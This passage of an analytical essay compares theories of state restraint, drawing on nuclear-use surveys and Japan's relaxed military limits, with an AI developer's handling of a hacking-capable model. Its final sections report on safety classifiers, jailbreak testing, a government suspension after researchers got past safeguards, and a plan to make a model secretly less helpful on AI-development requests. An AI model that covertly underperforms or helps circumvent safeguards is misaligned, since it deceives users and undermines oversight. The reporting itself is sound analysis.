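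The surveys also cast doubt on the political backlash that Nixon feared. Schwartz (2024) notes that NSC-68, an influential 1950 government paper, predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and that foreigners would object more. In experiments in the United States and India that Lawfare describes, between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the strike. If people judge a foreign government so leniently, a nuclear strike might harm a state's reputation less than Paul supposes. But none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, and a leader who expects outrage will be just as cautious if that expectation is wrong.

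Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from the Iran survey with variations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that most Americans believe strongly that it is wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. UMass Amherst reports that respondents were much less likely to approve of striking a city if the survey had first asked them to think about law and ethics. That question may have prompted them to give the respectable answer, but a survey that leaves ethics out is artificial too, because a president would hear from lawyers, allies and churches before a real strike. The result shows that the norm against killing civilians can influence people once they think of it, but it is weaker evidence about any special aversion to nuclear weapons.

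Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more generally that invented scenarios have no real political stakes. They based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. That made the politics real, but respondents' views of Trump must have been hard to separate from their views of the weapons.

The newest version of the Iran experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), surveyed 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024. They belonged to a paid online panel with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Different groups were told that continuing the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American troops, or were told nothing about troop deaths. A nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. This comes close to raising V step by step while holding the act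 constant. People opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of a strike as the expected American losses grew, so for many of them a large enough benefit could outweigh N. Even when the projected loss was only 100 troops, there was significant support for the strike that would kill 2 million civilians.

The respondents did not calculate well either. Support was higher when a strike cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though it saved 8,000 lives in both cases. Respondents also became more willing to accept the strike that killed 100,000 when the survey showed it beside the one that killed 2 million. And people with punitive views, such as support for the death penalty or a belief that some people deserve to suffer, were more likely to favour a nuclear strike. Some of them may have favoured it partly because it would hurt the enemy, which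 would make N negative in the model. The lack of a taboo therefore doesn't show that people are weighing strategic interests.

Polls are indirect evidence about restraint, because a president can order a nuclear strike without consulting the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that because public support for nuclear use is so high and so changeable, non-use may depend on elite restraint. He attributes the gap between elite and public opinion partly to how little most people know about nuclear weapons and how rarely they think about them. If he is right, an opinion formed during a ten-minute online survey is a poor guide to what an official would do after years of working on the subject.

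## Japan's relaxed limits as a test of the accounts

Japan has relaxed most of its self-imposed military limits, in public and on known dates, so researchers can study how that happened, as they cannot yet do for the end of the tradition of nuclear non-use.

| Limit | Adopted | Relaxed | Reason given | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending of at most 1% of national income | 1976 | 1986 on paper; 2022 in practice, with a 2% target | Defence plans cost more than 1% (1986); the worst security environment since the war (2022) | Cabinet decisions |
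| No arms exports | 1967, extended 1976 | Exceptions from 1983; five non-lethal categories in 2014; lethal weapons in April 2026 | Helping partners and sustaining Japan's arms industry | Cabinet policy |
| No collective self-defence, meaning the use of force for an ally when Japan is not under attack | 1972 | 2014 and 2015 | A more dangerous region that no country can face alone | Government reading of Article 9, then laws |
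| No weapons for striking foreign territory | 1950s | December 2022; first missiles deployed March 2026 | Missile defences alone can no longer cope | Cabinet policy |
| No possessing, producing or letting in nuclear weapons | 1967 | Not yet; emergency exception proposed November 2026 | The ban on entry weakens American deterrence | Policy statement and Diet resolution |

### Money and weapons

After the government dropped the 1% ceiling in 1986, defense spending stayed close to 1% for another thirty-five years. In December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's cabinet adopted three security documents, headed by the National Security Strategy, and set a target of 2% by fiscal 2027. Japan met the target in fiscal 2025 under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese state agency Xinhua in *Japan's ruling LDP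 calls for defense spending hike* (2026).

Japan's next five-year defence plan will be larger. *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government was considering up to 70 trillion yen, against 43 trillion in the current plan. It had started from about 60 trillion, but the ruling parties wanted more. Inflation and a weak yen explain some of the increase, and the government may also count coast guard and economic security spending to raise the total. Seventy trillion would average 14 trillion a year, or very roughly 2% of an economy of nearly 700 trillion yen. Japan has doubled the share of income it spends on defence, but President Trump has demanded 3.5%. *Japan will Trumps Forderung nach 3,5 Prozent Verteidigungsausgaben nicht übernehmen* (Ziegler, 2026) reported in October that Japan was not expected to accept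 this demand.

Japan relaxed its limits on arms exports through a long series of exceptions. Prime Minister Sato's 1967 rules barred exports to communist countries, countries under a UN arms embargo and countries at war or close to it, and a later cabinet extended the ban to almost all countries. Nakasone exempted military technology for the United States in 1983. In 2014 Shinzo Abe replaced the ban with rules that allowed exports of equipment for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Takaichi's government scrapped those categories and now allows exports of lethal weapons in principle. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, dates the change to 21 April 2026.

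Some deals preceded the new rules. When Australia chose a Japanese frigate in August 2025, Tokyo treated the sale as joint development, for which it already had an exception. The first transfer under the new rules may be five retired Abukuma-class small destroyers for the Philippines. The Security Distillery's *Domestic Political Conditions and the Acceleration of Japan-Philippines Security Cooperation* reports that the two governments agreed to the transfer in July 2026, but the article is not very reliable, since it calls the ships submarines.

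### Fighting for others and striking back

In 1972 the government told the Diet that Japan had a right of collective self-defence under international law but that the constitution did not let it use the right. Abe's cabinet reversed this conclusion on 1 July 2014. It kept the premise of the 1972 opinion, that Japan may use force when its people's lives and liberty are in fundamental danger, and added that an attack on a close partner could create such a danger. A year earlier, Abe had prepared for the change by choosing a diplomat who favoured it to head the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the office that interprets the constitution for the government. The bureau had always promoted its own lawyers to the post.

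The bills to put this into effect met fierce resistance in 2015. Three constitutional scholars, one of them invited by the ruling party, told the Diet that the bills were unconstitutional. Police counted about 30,000 protesters outside parliament on 30 August, and the organisers claimed 120,000. The Diet passed the bills in September.

Japan could end its ban on strike weapons without reinterpreting its constitution. In 1956 the government had said that Japan could lawfully hit a missile base abroad if it had no other means of defence, since the constitution did not require the Japanese to sit and wait for death. The government chose not to buy the weapons, a policy that the 2022 strategy ended. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) describes how the army deployed upgraded missiles with an expected range of more than 1,000 kilometres at Kumamoto in March 2026, and how the navy modified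 a destroyer to fire American Tomahawk cruise missiles. Japan still forbids its forces to strike before an attack has occurred. Nobody has settled whether the Diet would approve strikes on Chinese territory, or how Japan would coordinate them with the United States.

### A ban that let nuclear-armed ships through

Japan's non-nuclear principles were awkward from the start because the country relied on American nuclear weapons. In January 1968, a month after announcing the principles, Sato made them one of four pillars of nuclear policy, alongside the American deterrent, so that they would not overshadow the deterrent. Albessard argues that the same concern led later governments to refuse to make the principles law.

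American ships had been carrying nuclear weapons through Japan since 1953. *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu, 2026) describes how Prime Minister Kishi and President Eisenhower secretly agreed in 1960 that the Americans need not consult Japan about these visits. The United States never confirmed or denied that a ship carried nuclear weapons, so Japanese governments could say that nobody had asked them for permission and, after 1967, that they were observing the principle against introducing nuclear weapons into Japan. The Americans took "introduction" to mean placing weapons on Japanese territory, which excluded port calls.

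The principle still had some effect. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from Okinawa before returning the islands in 1972, largely because of Japanese opposition, although Sato and Nixon had secretly agreed that the weapons could be brought back in extreme circumstances. Public opposition prevented permanent bases for nuclear weapons, but not visits the public did not know about.

The visits ended around 1992, after the first President Bush ordered nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. In 2009 the Liberal Democrats lost power, and the new government investigated the secret agreements. Its foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told a Diet committee in March 2010 that if Japan's safety in an emergency depended on a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed ship, the government of the day would have to stake its political survival on the decision and explain it to the public.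 Later governments adopted his answer.

### Takaichi's exception

In a book published in 2024, the year before she became prime minister, Takaichi wrote that the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan was "not realistic" if the country expected American nuclear protection. She worried that a written promise to keep all three non-nuclear principles would get in the way in an ultimate crisis. In November 2025 she would not assure the Diet that the promise would survive the next revision of the security documents. *Japan edges towards hosting nuclear weapons* (Rajagopalan, 2025) reports that government sources told Kyodo the ban weakened American deterrence.

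Her party won a huge victory in the February 2026 election, but she remained careful about the principles. In August she said that the government still upheld them and that she could not discuss the wording of the new documents, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. *非核三原則と原潜* (川崎, 2026), a newsletter by an anti-nuclear campaigner, reports that on 14 October she told a Diet committee that the wording was open to review.

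On 5 November, Kyodo reported that the leading option was to keep the three principles and add a position allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. Xinhua relayed the report to foreign readers in *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). Five days later, Jiji Press confirmed the main points in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) and added that the government was inclined to include the substance of Okada's answer in the documents. The Liberal Democrats and their partner, the Japan Innovation Party, opened working-level talks the same day.

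The cabinet had not adopted the new text by 5 December, when Jiji's report on the defence budget called the revision "upcoming". The government was aiming to adopt it by the end of the year. The exception is therefore a proposal and may change.

Its military value is also in dispute. Port calls in Japan would become a practical question only around 2034, when the United States plans to put a new nuclear-armed cruise missile on attack submarines. Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former official, wants more than Okada's formula. In Adnkronos' *Nuke-Armed Ship’s Call on Japan to Help Deter China*, he argues that deterrence will not work unless Japan admits American ships even when it is unclear whether they carry nuclear weapons. Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, replies in Jiji Press' *Deterrence Can Be Enhanced without Nonnuclear Rule Change* (2026) that Japan can strengthen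 deterrence without changing the principles. The government's expert panel was divided in June. According to Jiji Press' *Experts Cautious about Revising Japan's Nonnuclear Principles*, a former head of the armed forces called for a change and three members were cautious, but nobody clearly argued for leaving the principles alone.

The government is also rewriting the preamble to its arms-export rules, and may delete a statement that Japan will not become a military power that threatens others and will observe the non-nuclear principles. The official reason, reported by Kyodo and relayed in 詹's *高市早苗盼望實踐* (2026), is that the statement has no direct connection with exports. The new text would still call Japan a peaceful nation and keep its defence-only policy. A government source was blunter, telling the newspaper Asahi that the old wording dated from the coalition with the more cautious Komeito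 and no longer suited a government that wanted to export more arms, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The source's explanation is easier to believe, because the statement had no more connection with exports when an earlier cabinet put it in.

### What voters will accept

Polls show more support than opposition among Japanese for keeping the non-nuclear principles, but the margin varies widely between polls. In a December 2025 poll by the newspaper Nikkei, which Kuramitsu cites, 46% wanted to uphold the principles and 39% wanted to review them. Sputnik's *民調：多數日本民眾支持堅持“無核三原則* (2026) reports that 59% were for defending them and 33% against in a July 2026 survey by the public broadcaster NHK. Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026) reports 76% support in a poll conducted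 in June and July by an association of Kyodo and its member newspapers. The thirty-point spread over eight months probably reflects differences in questions and methods more than changes in opinion.

A Japanese bomb has much less support. In January 2026, after an official told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, 62.6% of respondents disagreed and 16.7% agreed, according to Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Even among supporters of Takaichi's cabinet, 57.6% were opposed.

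The Japanese public does not reject American nuclear protection, though. In a 2023 survey that Albessard cites, 66.8% supported efforts towards nuclear disarmament, but 85% wanted to keep the American nuclear deterrent. Global Times' *日本最新民调公布* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents in the poll by Kyodo's association opposed "nuclear sharing", under which Japan would host American weapons. People seem to want the weapons to exist, but not in Japan. A strict pacifist would give up the deterrent too, whereas Lind's buck-passer would like this combination as long as it worked.

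Japanese voters are more willing to support stronger defence than to pay for it. In The Yomiuri Shimbun's *74% of Japanese want stronger defence* (2026), a survey of 2,085 voters, few thought higher taxes were the best way to fund it.

Japan's government relaxed its rules on lethal arms exports in April 2026 without majority public support. Opposition to such exports had fallen from 60.4% in August 2023 to 48.2% in March 2026, but only 27% were in favour, according to Jiji Press' *48 Pct of Japanese Oppose Exporting Lethal Weapons* (2026). CGTN reported that polls in May by NHK and Kyodo found 52% and 57.2% against the change, respectively.

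Paul Midford's *Rethinking Japanese Public Opinion and Security* (2011) anticipated most of this pattern. Midford argues that the Japanese, who were never simply pacifist, accept military force to defend their own territory but doubt that it achieves much abroad. This attitude, which he calls defensive realism, fits a public that wants stronger defences and dislikes selling weapons. But Midford also thinks that public opinion constrains governments, and the decision on exports is evidence against this, since a government that had just won a landslide could ignore the majority on an issue that few people vote on.

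### Four questions for each account

A good account should have told us whether a limit would go, when, in which order and in what form.

| Question | Constructivist account | Realist account | Mixed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Partly right: expected less change | Right for four limits; untested for the bomb | Right |
| When | Too slow | Right about the decade, not the year | No dates |
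| In which order | Mostly right | Right about the bomb, poor on exports | Partly right |
| In what form | Right | Makes no prediction | Right, but not distinctive |

Realists best predicted whether Japan would relax its limits. It relaxed four of the five as China grew stronger and doubts about the United States increased. Berger thought rapid change would require a major shock, but Japan has changed quickly since 2014 with the alliance intact and no attack on its cities. This counts less against Katzenstein, because he always expected politicians to remake the norm.

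Japan's refusal to build a nuclear bomb is the limit that realists most need to explain, and calculation explains much of it. Albessard notes that government studies in 1968, 1970 and 1995 all stopped short of recommending a bomb because the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Building one would take time, and China, North Korea and Russia would know about it and might retaliate before it was finished. He concludes that Japan's refusal is a deliberate choice more than an aversion. But public opposition is among the disadvantages he lists, so the norm still affects the decision even if officials do not share it.

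The realists' prediction about what Japan would do if the American guarantee failed is still untested. Experts may worry about Trump's reliability, but most members of the public surveyed in February 2026 by ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo, thought the United States would probably intervene if China, Russia or North Korea attacked Japan.

All the accounts have more trouble explaining the timing. China's military budget overtook Japan's about a decade before the 2014 decision, and the threat did not suddenly grow in the spring of 2026. Political changes come closer to explaining the dates. Abe needed a new head of the legislation bureau before he could reinterpret Article 9. Komeito left the coalition in October 2025 after twenty-six years as the Liberal Democrats' ally, and the limits on lethal exports ended six months later. Japan's restraint looks like the kind that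 lasts until someone who does not share it gains the power to decide. Realists can reply that a growing threat helps such people win elections. That is plausible for Takaichi, but nobody could have used it to predict the year.

The order in which Japan relaxed its limits only partly helps to distinguish the accounts. The ban on having nuclear weapons has lasted longest. A constructivist would expect this because that limit is the one most closely tied to Hiroshima, and a realist would expect it because a Japanese bomb would duplicate American ones at great risk. The ban on arms exports distinguishes the accounts better. Selling weapons would have earned money and supported Japanese industry without drawing the country into any war, so a government that cared only about power and money should have lifted the ban early, but Japan kept much of it for almost sixty years.

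The mercantile realism of Heginbotham and Samuels offers a partial answer, that arming now helps industry more than it hurts trade. In its latest defence white paper, the government stresses that defence investment benefits the wider economy and people's lives, according to CNA's *Japan casts military buildup as path to economic prosperity* (2026). But Japanese arms makers would have welcomed foreign customers in the 1980s too, and the theory does not explain why the gains to industry came to outweigh the harm to trade only recently.

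Izumikawa's point about distrust of the old right helps explain why some changes met more resistance than others. Abe, who was Kishi's grandson and wanted to revise the constitution, faced the largest protests in decades over the 2015 laws. Kishida, who represented Hiroshima and had a reputation as a dove, met far less opposition when he announced strike missiles and a doubled defense budget, and polls that month found more people for the missiles than against them. The comparison is imperfect because the 2015 laws were about fighting for an ally and the 2022 decision came after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Takaichi fits the explanation less well, since her politics are closer to Abe's than to Kishida's and voters gave her a landslide.

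Japan still seems to fear entrapment. In the ROLES survey, 37.8% named being dragged into a war as an imminent threat to Japan, and in the poll by Kyodo's association, 90% gave little or no support to American military action against Iran and Venezuela. Given this fear, it is surprising that Japan gave up the ban on collective self-defence, its best excuse for staying out of American wars, before it bought strike missiles. The survival condition in the 2015 laws may explain this, because it still lets a prime minister refuse to join them.

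By Berger's test, major changes should meet open resistance. The 2015 laws clearly did. The 2022 decision to buy missiles that could hit bases in another country met so little that it nearly fails the test, unless the purchase counts as a minor change. In 2026 protesters have gathered outside the prime minister's office, and Global Times cites a Kyodo report that 82 local assemblies have petitioned the national government or the Diet to uphold the non-nuclear principles or make them law. This is real opposition, but so far it has not changed the government's policy on exports.

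### A rule with exceptions

The form of the changes is the best evidence for the constructivist account. Japan has not amended Article 9, and governments presented almost every relaxation as consistent with the old rule. They could have been more direct about the ban on nuclear entry, for which Kuramitsu sets out four options: drop it, adopt the American definition that excludes port calls, keep it with Okada's emergency exception, or enforce it strictly. The government is leaning towards the exception, which changes the least on paper.

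In *Japan as a Global Military Power* (2022), Christopher Hughes, a specialist on Japan's armed forces, argues that Japan is abandoning the cautious strategy of the Yoshida years and becoming a far more capable partner in American military plans, well beyond its own region. He thinks the old language of restraint hides how much has changed. Many Japanese seem to agree about the direction. In an Asahi survey reported by Financial News (2026), 83% said that the constitution's pacifist premise was being shaken.

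A rule's wording is a poor guide to how much it restrains anyone. Japan dropped the 1% ceiling in 1986, but its governments kept obeying it for a generation. American ships broke the ban on nuclear entry for decades while it was still in force. A better way to tell whether a norm still binds is to look for cases where a government did not do something that it wanted to do or that an ally requested.

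In 2019, four years after Japan's new security laws, the United States formed a naval coalition to protect shipping near the Strait of Hormuz. Japan stayed out and sent a destroyer on a separate mission to gather information. As in 1987, its ties with Iran and need for oil gave it good reasons to stay out apart from the norm. Japan has still never used its right of collective self-defence, and its forces have not fought a war since 1945. Hughes is persuasive about what those forces can now do, but the record gives less support to the view that only a lack of capability held them back.

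In *Japan's Aging Peace* (2021), the book that McClean and colleagues discussed, Tom Phuong Le argues that Japan's ageing, shrinking population limits its military ambitions, as do its antimilitarist norms and institutions. In fiscal 2023 the Self-Defense Forces recruited only about half the people they wanted. If Le is right, some of Japan's apparent restraint is inability, and the country will find it easier to spend a 70-trillion-yen budget on missiles than on soldiers. The constraint is looser at sea and in the air than on land, since Japan's newest frigates need about half the crew of its older destroyers.

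The effect of the nuclear exception depends largely on wording the cabinet has not yet chosen. Okada's answer covered a temporary port call when nothing else could protect Japan, and it made the government accountable to voters at the risk of losing power. If the text kept those conditions, it would mostly write down what every government since 2010 has said, and would be more honest than the secret arrangement of 1960. If it referred only to "emergencies", a future cabinet would decide what counts as one, and the exception might cover weapons stationed on land. A 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bomb, interviewed for NCC長崎文化放送's *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案 被爆者「その前に政府はやるべきことがある」* (2026), warned that exceptions gain force once they exist. The history of the arms-export ban supports his warning, since it began to acquire exceptions in 1983 and by 2026 they had replaced the rule.

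## What each account says about an AI developer that holds back

Japan built modern warships for decades and declined to sell them abroad. An AI developer that trains a dangerous model and lets only a few organisations use it is in a similar position, because it too has the capability and gives up sales. Berger, Lind, Miyashita and Izumikawa developed their explanations for states, and none of them extended these to companies. Extending them only works if the factors that mattered in Japan have counterparts in a company.

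### Rivals, protectors and missions

For an AI developer, the counterpart of a foreign threat is a rival developer. A rival's better model can take away a company's customers, researchers and investors, though it does not endanger anyone's territory. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed a statement, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces on his website. They warned that AI research might accelerate beyond human control, and said each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories described both a norm they held and an interest that kept their companies from acting on it.

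For an AI developer, investors, cloud companies and governments take the place of the protecting ally. Patient investors let a company turn down revenue, much as American protection let Japan keep a small army. A government can protect a cautious company by holding its rivals to the same rules. But these protectors are less dependable than the United States has been for Japan. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* points out that Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of the computing that runs its models. Yet a report by Amazon's researchers led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

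Buck-passing also works differently for an AI developer than for Japan. Japan built many of its own weapons but left much of its defense to its ally, which made it look restrained. A developer can't leave its investors to build the models, because they are paying it to do that. But it can leave others to prevent harm, by releasing a model early and letting software companies and the police deal with the consequences. A buck-passing developer would therefore show less restraint than other developers.

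In a company, the norm likely comes from the founding mission, the beliefs of staff and the customs of their profession. According to Stratechery, Anthropic's founders believed that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. In computer security, people who find a flaw customarily tell the software's maintainers and give them time to fix it before publishing.

### Three forces in a company

A version of each of Izumikawa's three forces (pacifism, distrust of the old right and fear of entrapment) can operate inside a developer.

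For an AI developer, the counterpart of pacifism is an aversion to the harm itself. Engineers may not want to help anyone shut down a hospital's computers. This aversion should no longer hold back a release once they believe safeguards will prevent such uses.

Distrust of the people who would control the capability worked against rearmament in Japan, where voters distrusted their own leaders. In an AI developer, it can speed up the building of a capability while limiting who may use it. Staff may distrust their bosses too, but they also distrust criminals, foreign governments and rival companies, which gives them a reason to build a capability before somebody worse does, and a reason not to share it. When Anthropic announced its most capable hacking model in April 2026, it warned that such abilities would soon spread to less careful actors, and argued that the United States and its allies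 must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

For an AI developer, fear of entrapment is the fear of being drawn into a government's or customer's uses of its technology, such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War earlier in 2026 was about these uses. A company can try to manage this danger through contracts, so we expect the fear to ease when a customer accepts binding terms and to grow when a customer demands freedom to use the technology for anything legal.

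### Where the comparison is weak

Realism is a theory of actors with no authority above them, but companies are subject to law. The US government can order a model off the market, as it did in June 2026, and a company that obeys is not showing restraint. A company may also hold back because it expects such an order, and this looks voluntary to outsiders.

An engineer who dislikes a release can leave for a competitor, whereas Japanese voters who hated the 2015 security laws remained part of the electorate. Stratechery describes OpenAI as having lost huge amounts of talent, particularly to Anthropic. Such departures hurt the company that relaxes its limits, but they also remove the people most likely to resist the next relaxation. The norm may then weaken in one company and grow stronger in another, with an unclear effect on the industry.

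At an AI developer, only a few people make the decisions, and they leave much less evidence than a democracy does. There are no parliamentary debates or seventy-year series of opinion polls, and a company's public explanations of its restraint also advertise its product. Abe needed an election victory and a new head of the legislation bureau before he could reinterpret Article 9, while a chief executive might need only one meeting to end a company's restraint.

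How long restraint lasts may matter most. Japan kept much of its arms-export ban for almost sixty years, so people grew up with it and came to take it for granted. Restraint at an AI company may last only a few months. The shift from calculation to rule-following that March and Olsen describe takes longer than that, so any norm in a young company must come mainly from convictions people held when they joined.

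### What each account predicts

The accounts still lead to different forecasts. The time spans below are Japan's decades, roughly scaled down for an industry where a model can be out of date within months.

| Question | Norm (Berger, Katzenstein) | Interest (Lind) | Norm resting on interest (Miyashita) | Separate forces (Izumikawa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ends restraint? | Norm-holders leave, or leaders reinterpret the mission | Restraint costs more than it saves | Money or security runs short | Whatever removes the force at work |
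| How fast? | Many months, with staff protests | Weeks | Some months after the shortage begins | Depends on the force |
| What justification? | Faithfulness to the mission | No prediction | The mission, read more loosely | An answer to the particular objection |
| What if a new leader takes over? | Possibly abrupt change | Little change | Depends on the finances | Matters most if staff distrust the leader |
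| What if a rival advances? | Little effect at first | Quick imitation | The norm weakens if revenue falls | May strengthen the case for building |

The best test would use cases where a company's leader changes or a rival advances, but not both. If interest explains restraint, a new chief executive facing the same market should behave like the old one, while a rival's launch should have an effect within weeks. If a norm explains it, a new chief executive may behave differently, and a rival's launch should have little immediate effect. Some companies have competitor clauses, which tie their safeguards to what rivals do, and invoking them would support the interest account.

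A release that follows better safeguards, however, does little to distinguish the accounts, because all of them predict it. In the earlier model, a safeguard that prevents misuse lowers both the strategic cost S, because the company runs less risk of lawsuits and government anger, and the normative cost N, because staff have less to object to.

### Mythos Preview: built, used and held back

In early 2026 Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage company infrastructure, then gave staff access on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the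 model generally available.

Anthropic had built the capability and its staff were using it, but the company held back the general release. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. All of them had to agree to use the model only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the restriction. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers with the same model could exploit such flaws faster than anyone fixed them, so the company wanted to give defenders a head start. For unfixed flaws, it published only a hash, a digital fingerprint that could later prove what it had known. This is close to the security profession's usual practice. Willison (2026),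 a software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for partners and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

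Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman runs a competitor, and his comparison is wrong about who was paying, since the $100 million was the value of credits that Anthropic was giving away. But his criticism does not depend on the figure. Free credits are a good way to get the world's largest software companies used to a product, and Low (2026) reposted a related argument that withholding something makes people want it more.

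It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Anthropic was probably also short of computing power. When it released a cheaper model of the same class in June, it planned to remove the model from its subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to millions of people in April, it gave up less by holding the model back than it seemed to.

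According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic therefore went beyond its own rules, and either conscience or fear of being blamed for a disaster could explain why.

### Fable 5 and the end of the restriction

Anthropic widened access before it ended the restriction. On 2 June it admitted about 150 more organisations and said that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to selected users.

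Fable 5 works with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

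This was only a partial reversal. Anthropic gave the public a model of the same class without the hacking ability, and could now sell nearly everything else the model did. Japan's 2014 export rules were similar in allowing equipment for rescue and transport but still excluding lethal weapons.

Anthropic's conduct gives some support to the norm account. In April the company made wide release conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and in June it judged that it had met this condition. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards. It also accepted some disadvantages. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, which made Fable 5 less useful to scientists. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, even if it had previously promised to keep none.

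But if a norm did give way, it did so in nine weeks, which is very fast. Anthropic said that its priority was to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even with safeguards that blocked too much. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another passage in Low's post describes the launch as a way to profit from investor interest. No rival had forced the decision, since by Anthropic's account its model was still the best at cybersecurity. A realist could answer that a company profits most from a lead before rivals catch up. Outsiders tested the safeguards, but Anthropic, which stood to profit from the release, decided whether they were good enough.

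Anthropic's refusal to pause a release may be the most revealing evidence. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a repost of reporting by Axios, says that the Trump administration tried and failed to get the company to pause it. The request gave Anthropic a respectable excuse to hold back if it badly wanted to, and a company that held back mainly out of fear of the government should also have agreed. Refusing makes most sense if Anthropic was eager to sell, confident in its safeguards, or both. This reporting should carry limited weight, though, because it appeared while the government and the company were in open dispute.

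Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in their safety mission, and that the policies they justify by it repeatedly benefit the business, which the article sarcastically calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". Oren made a similar argument about how Japanese leaders perceived threats. Anthropic's mission is also a little like Yoshida's "merchant nation", which combined the ideal of peace with making money. A company founded to make AI safe by building it can treat almost any release as part of its mission. The norm and the interest then seldom conflict, so observers have few chances to see which is stronger.

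One of Fable 5's safeguards shows how hard it can be to tell norms from strategic interest. At launch, Anthropic planned to make the model secretly less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. That reason reflects distrust of other developers' control, but the limit also hampers competitors. After criticism, the company kept the limit but agreed to tell users when it passed such requests to the weaker model. Both explanations are consistent with that decision.

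### The government steps in

Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced AI.

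The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon's researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. The suspension was not restraint, because Anthropic wanted to sell the model and was legally required to stop.

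The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The company also called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A realist would see a weaker party making concessions to a stronger one and hoping that its rivals will have to make them too, but a company that believed in strict safety rules would also want them to apply to everyone.

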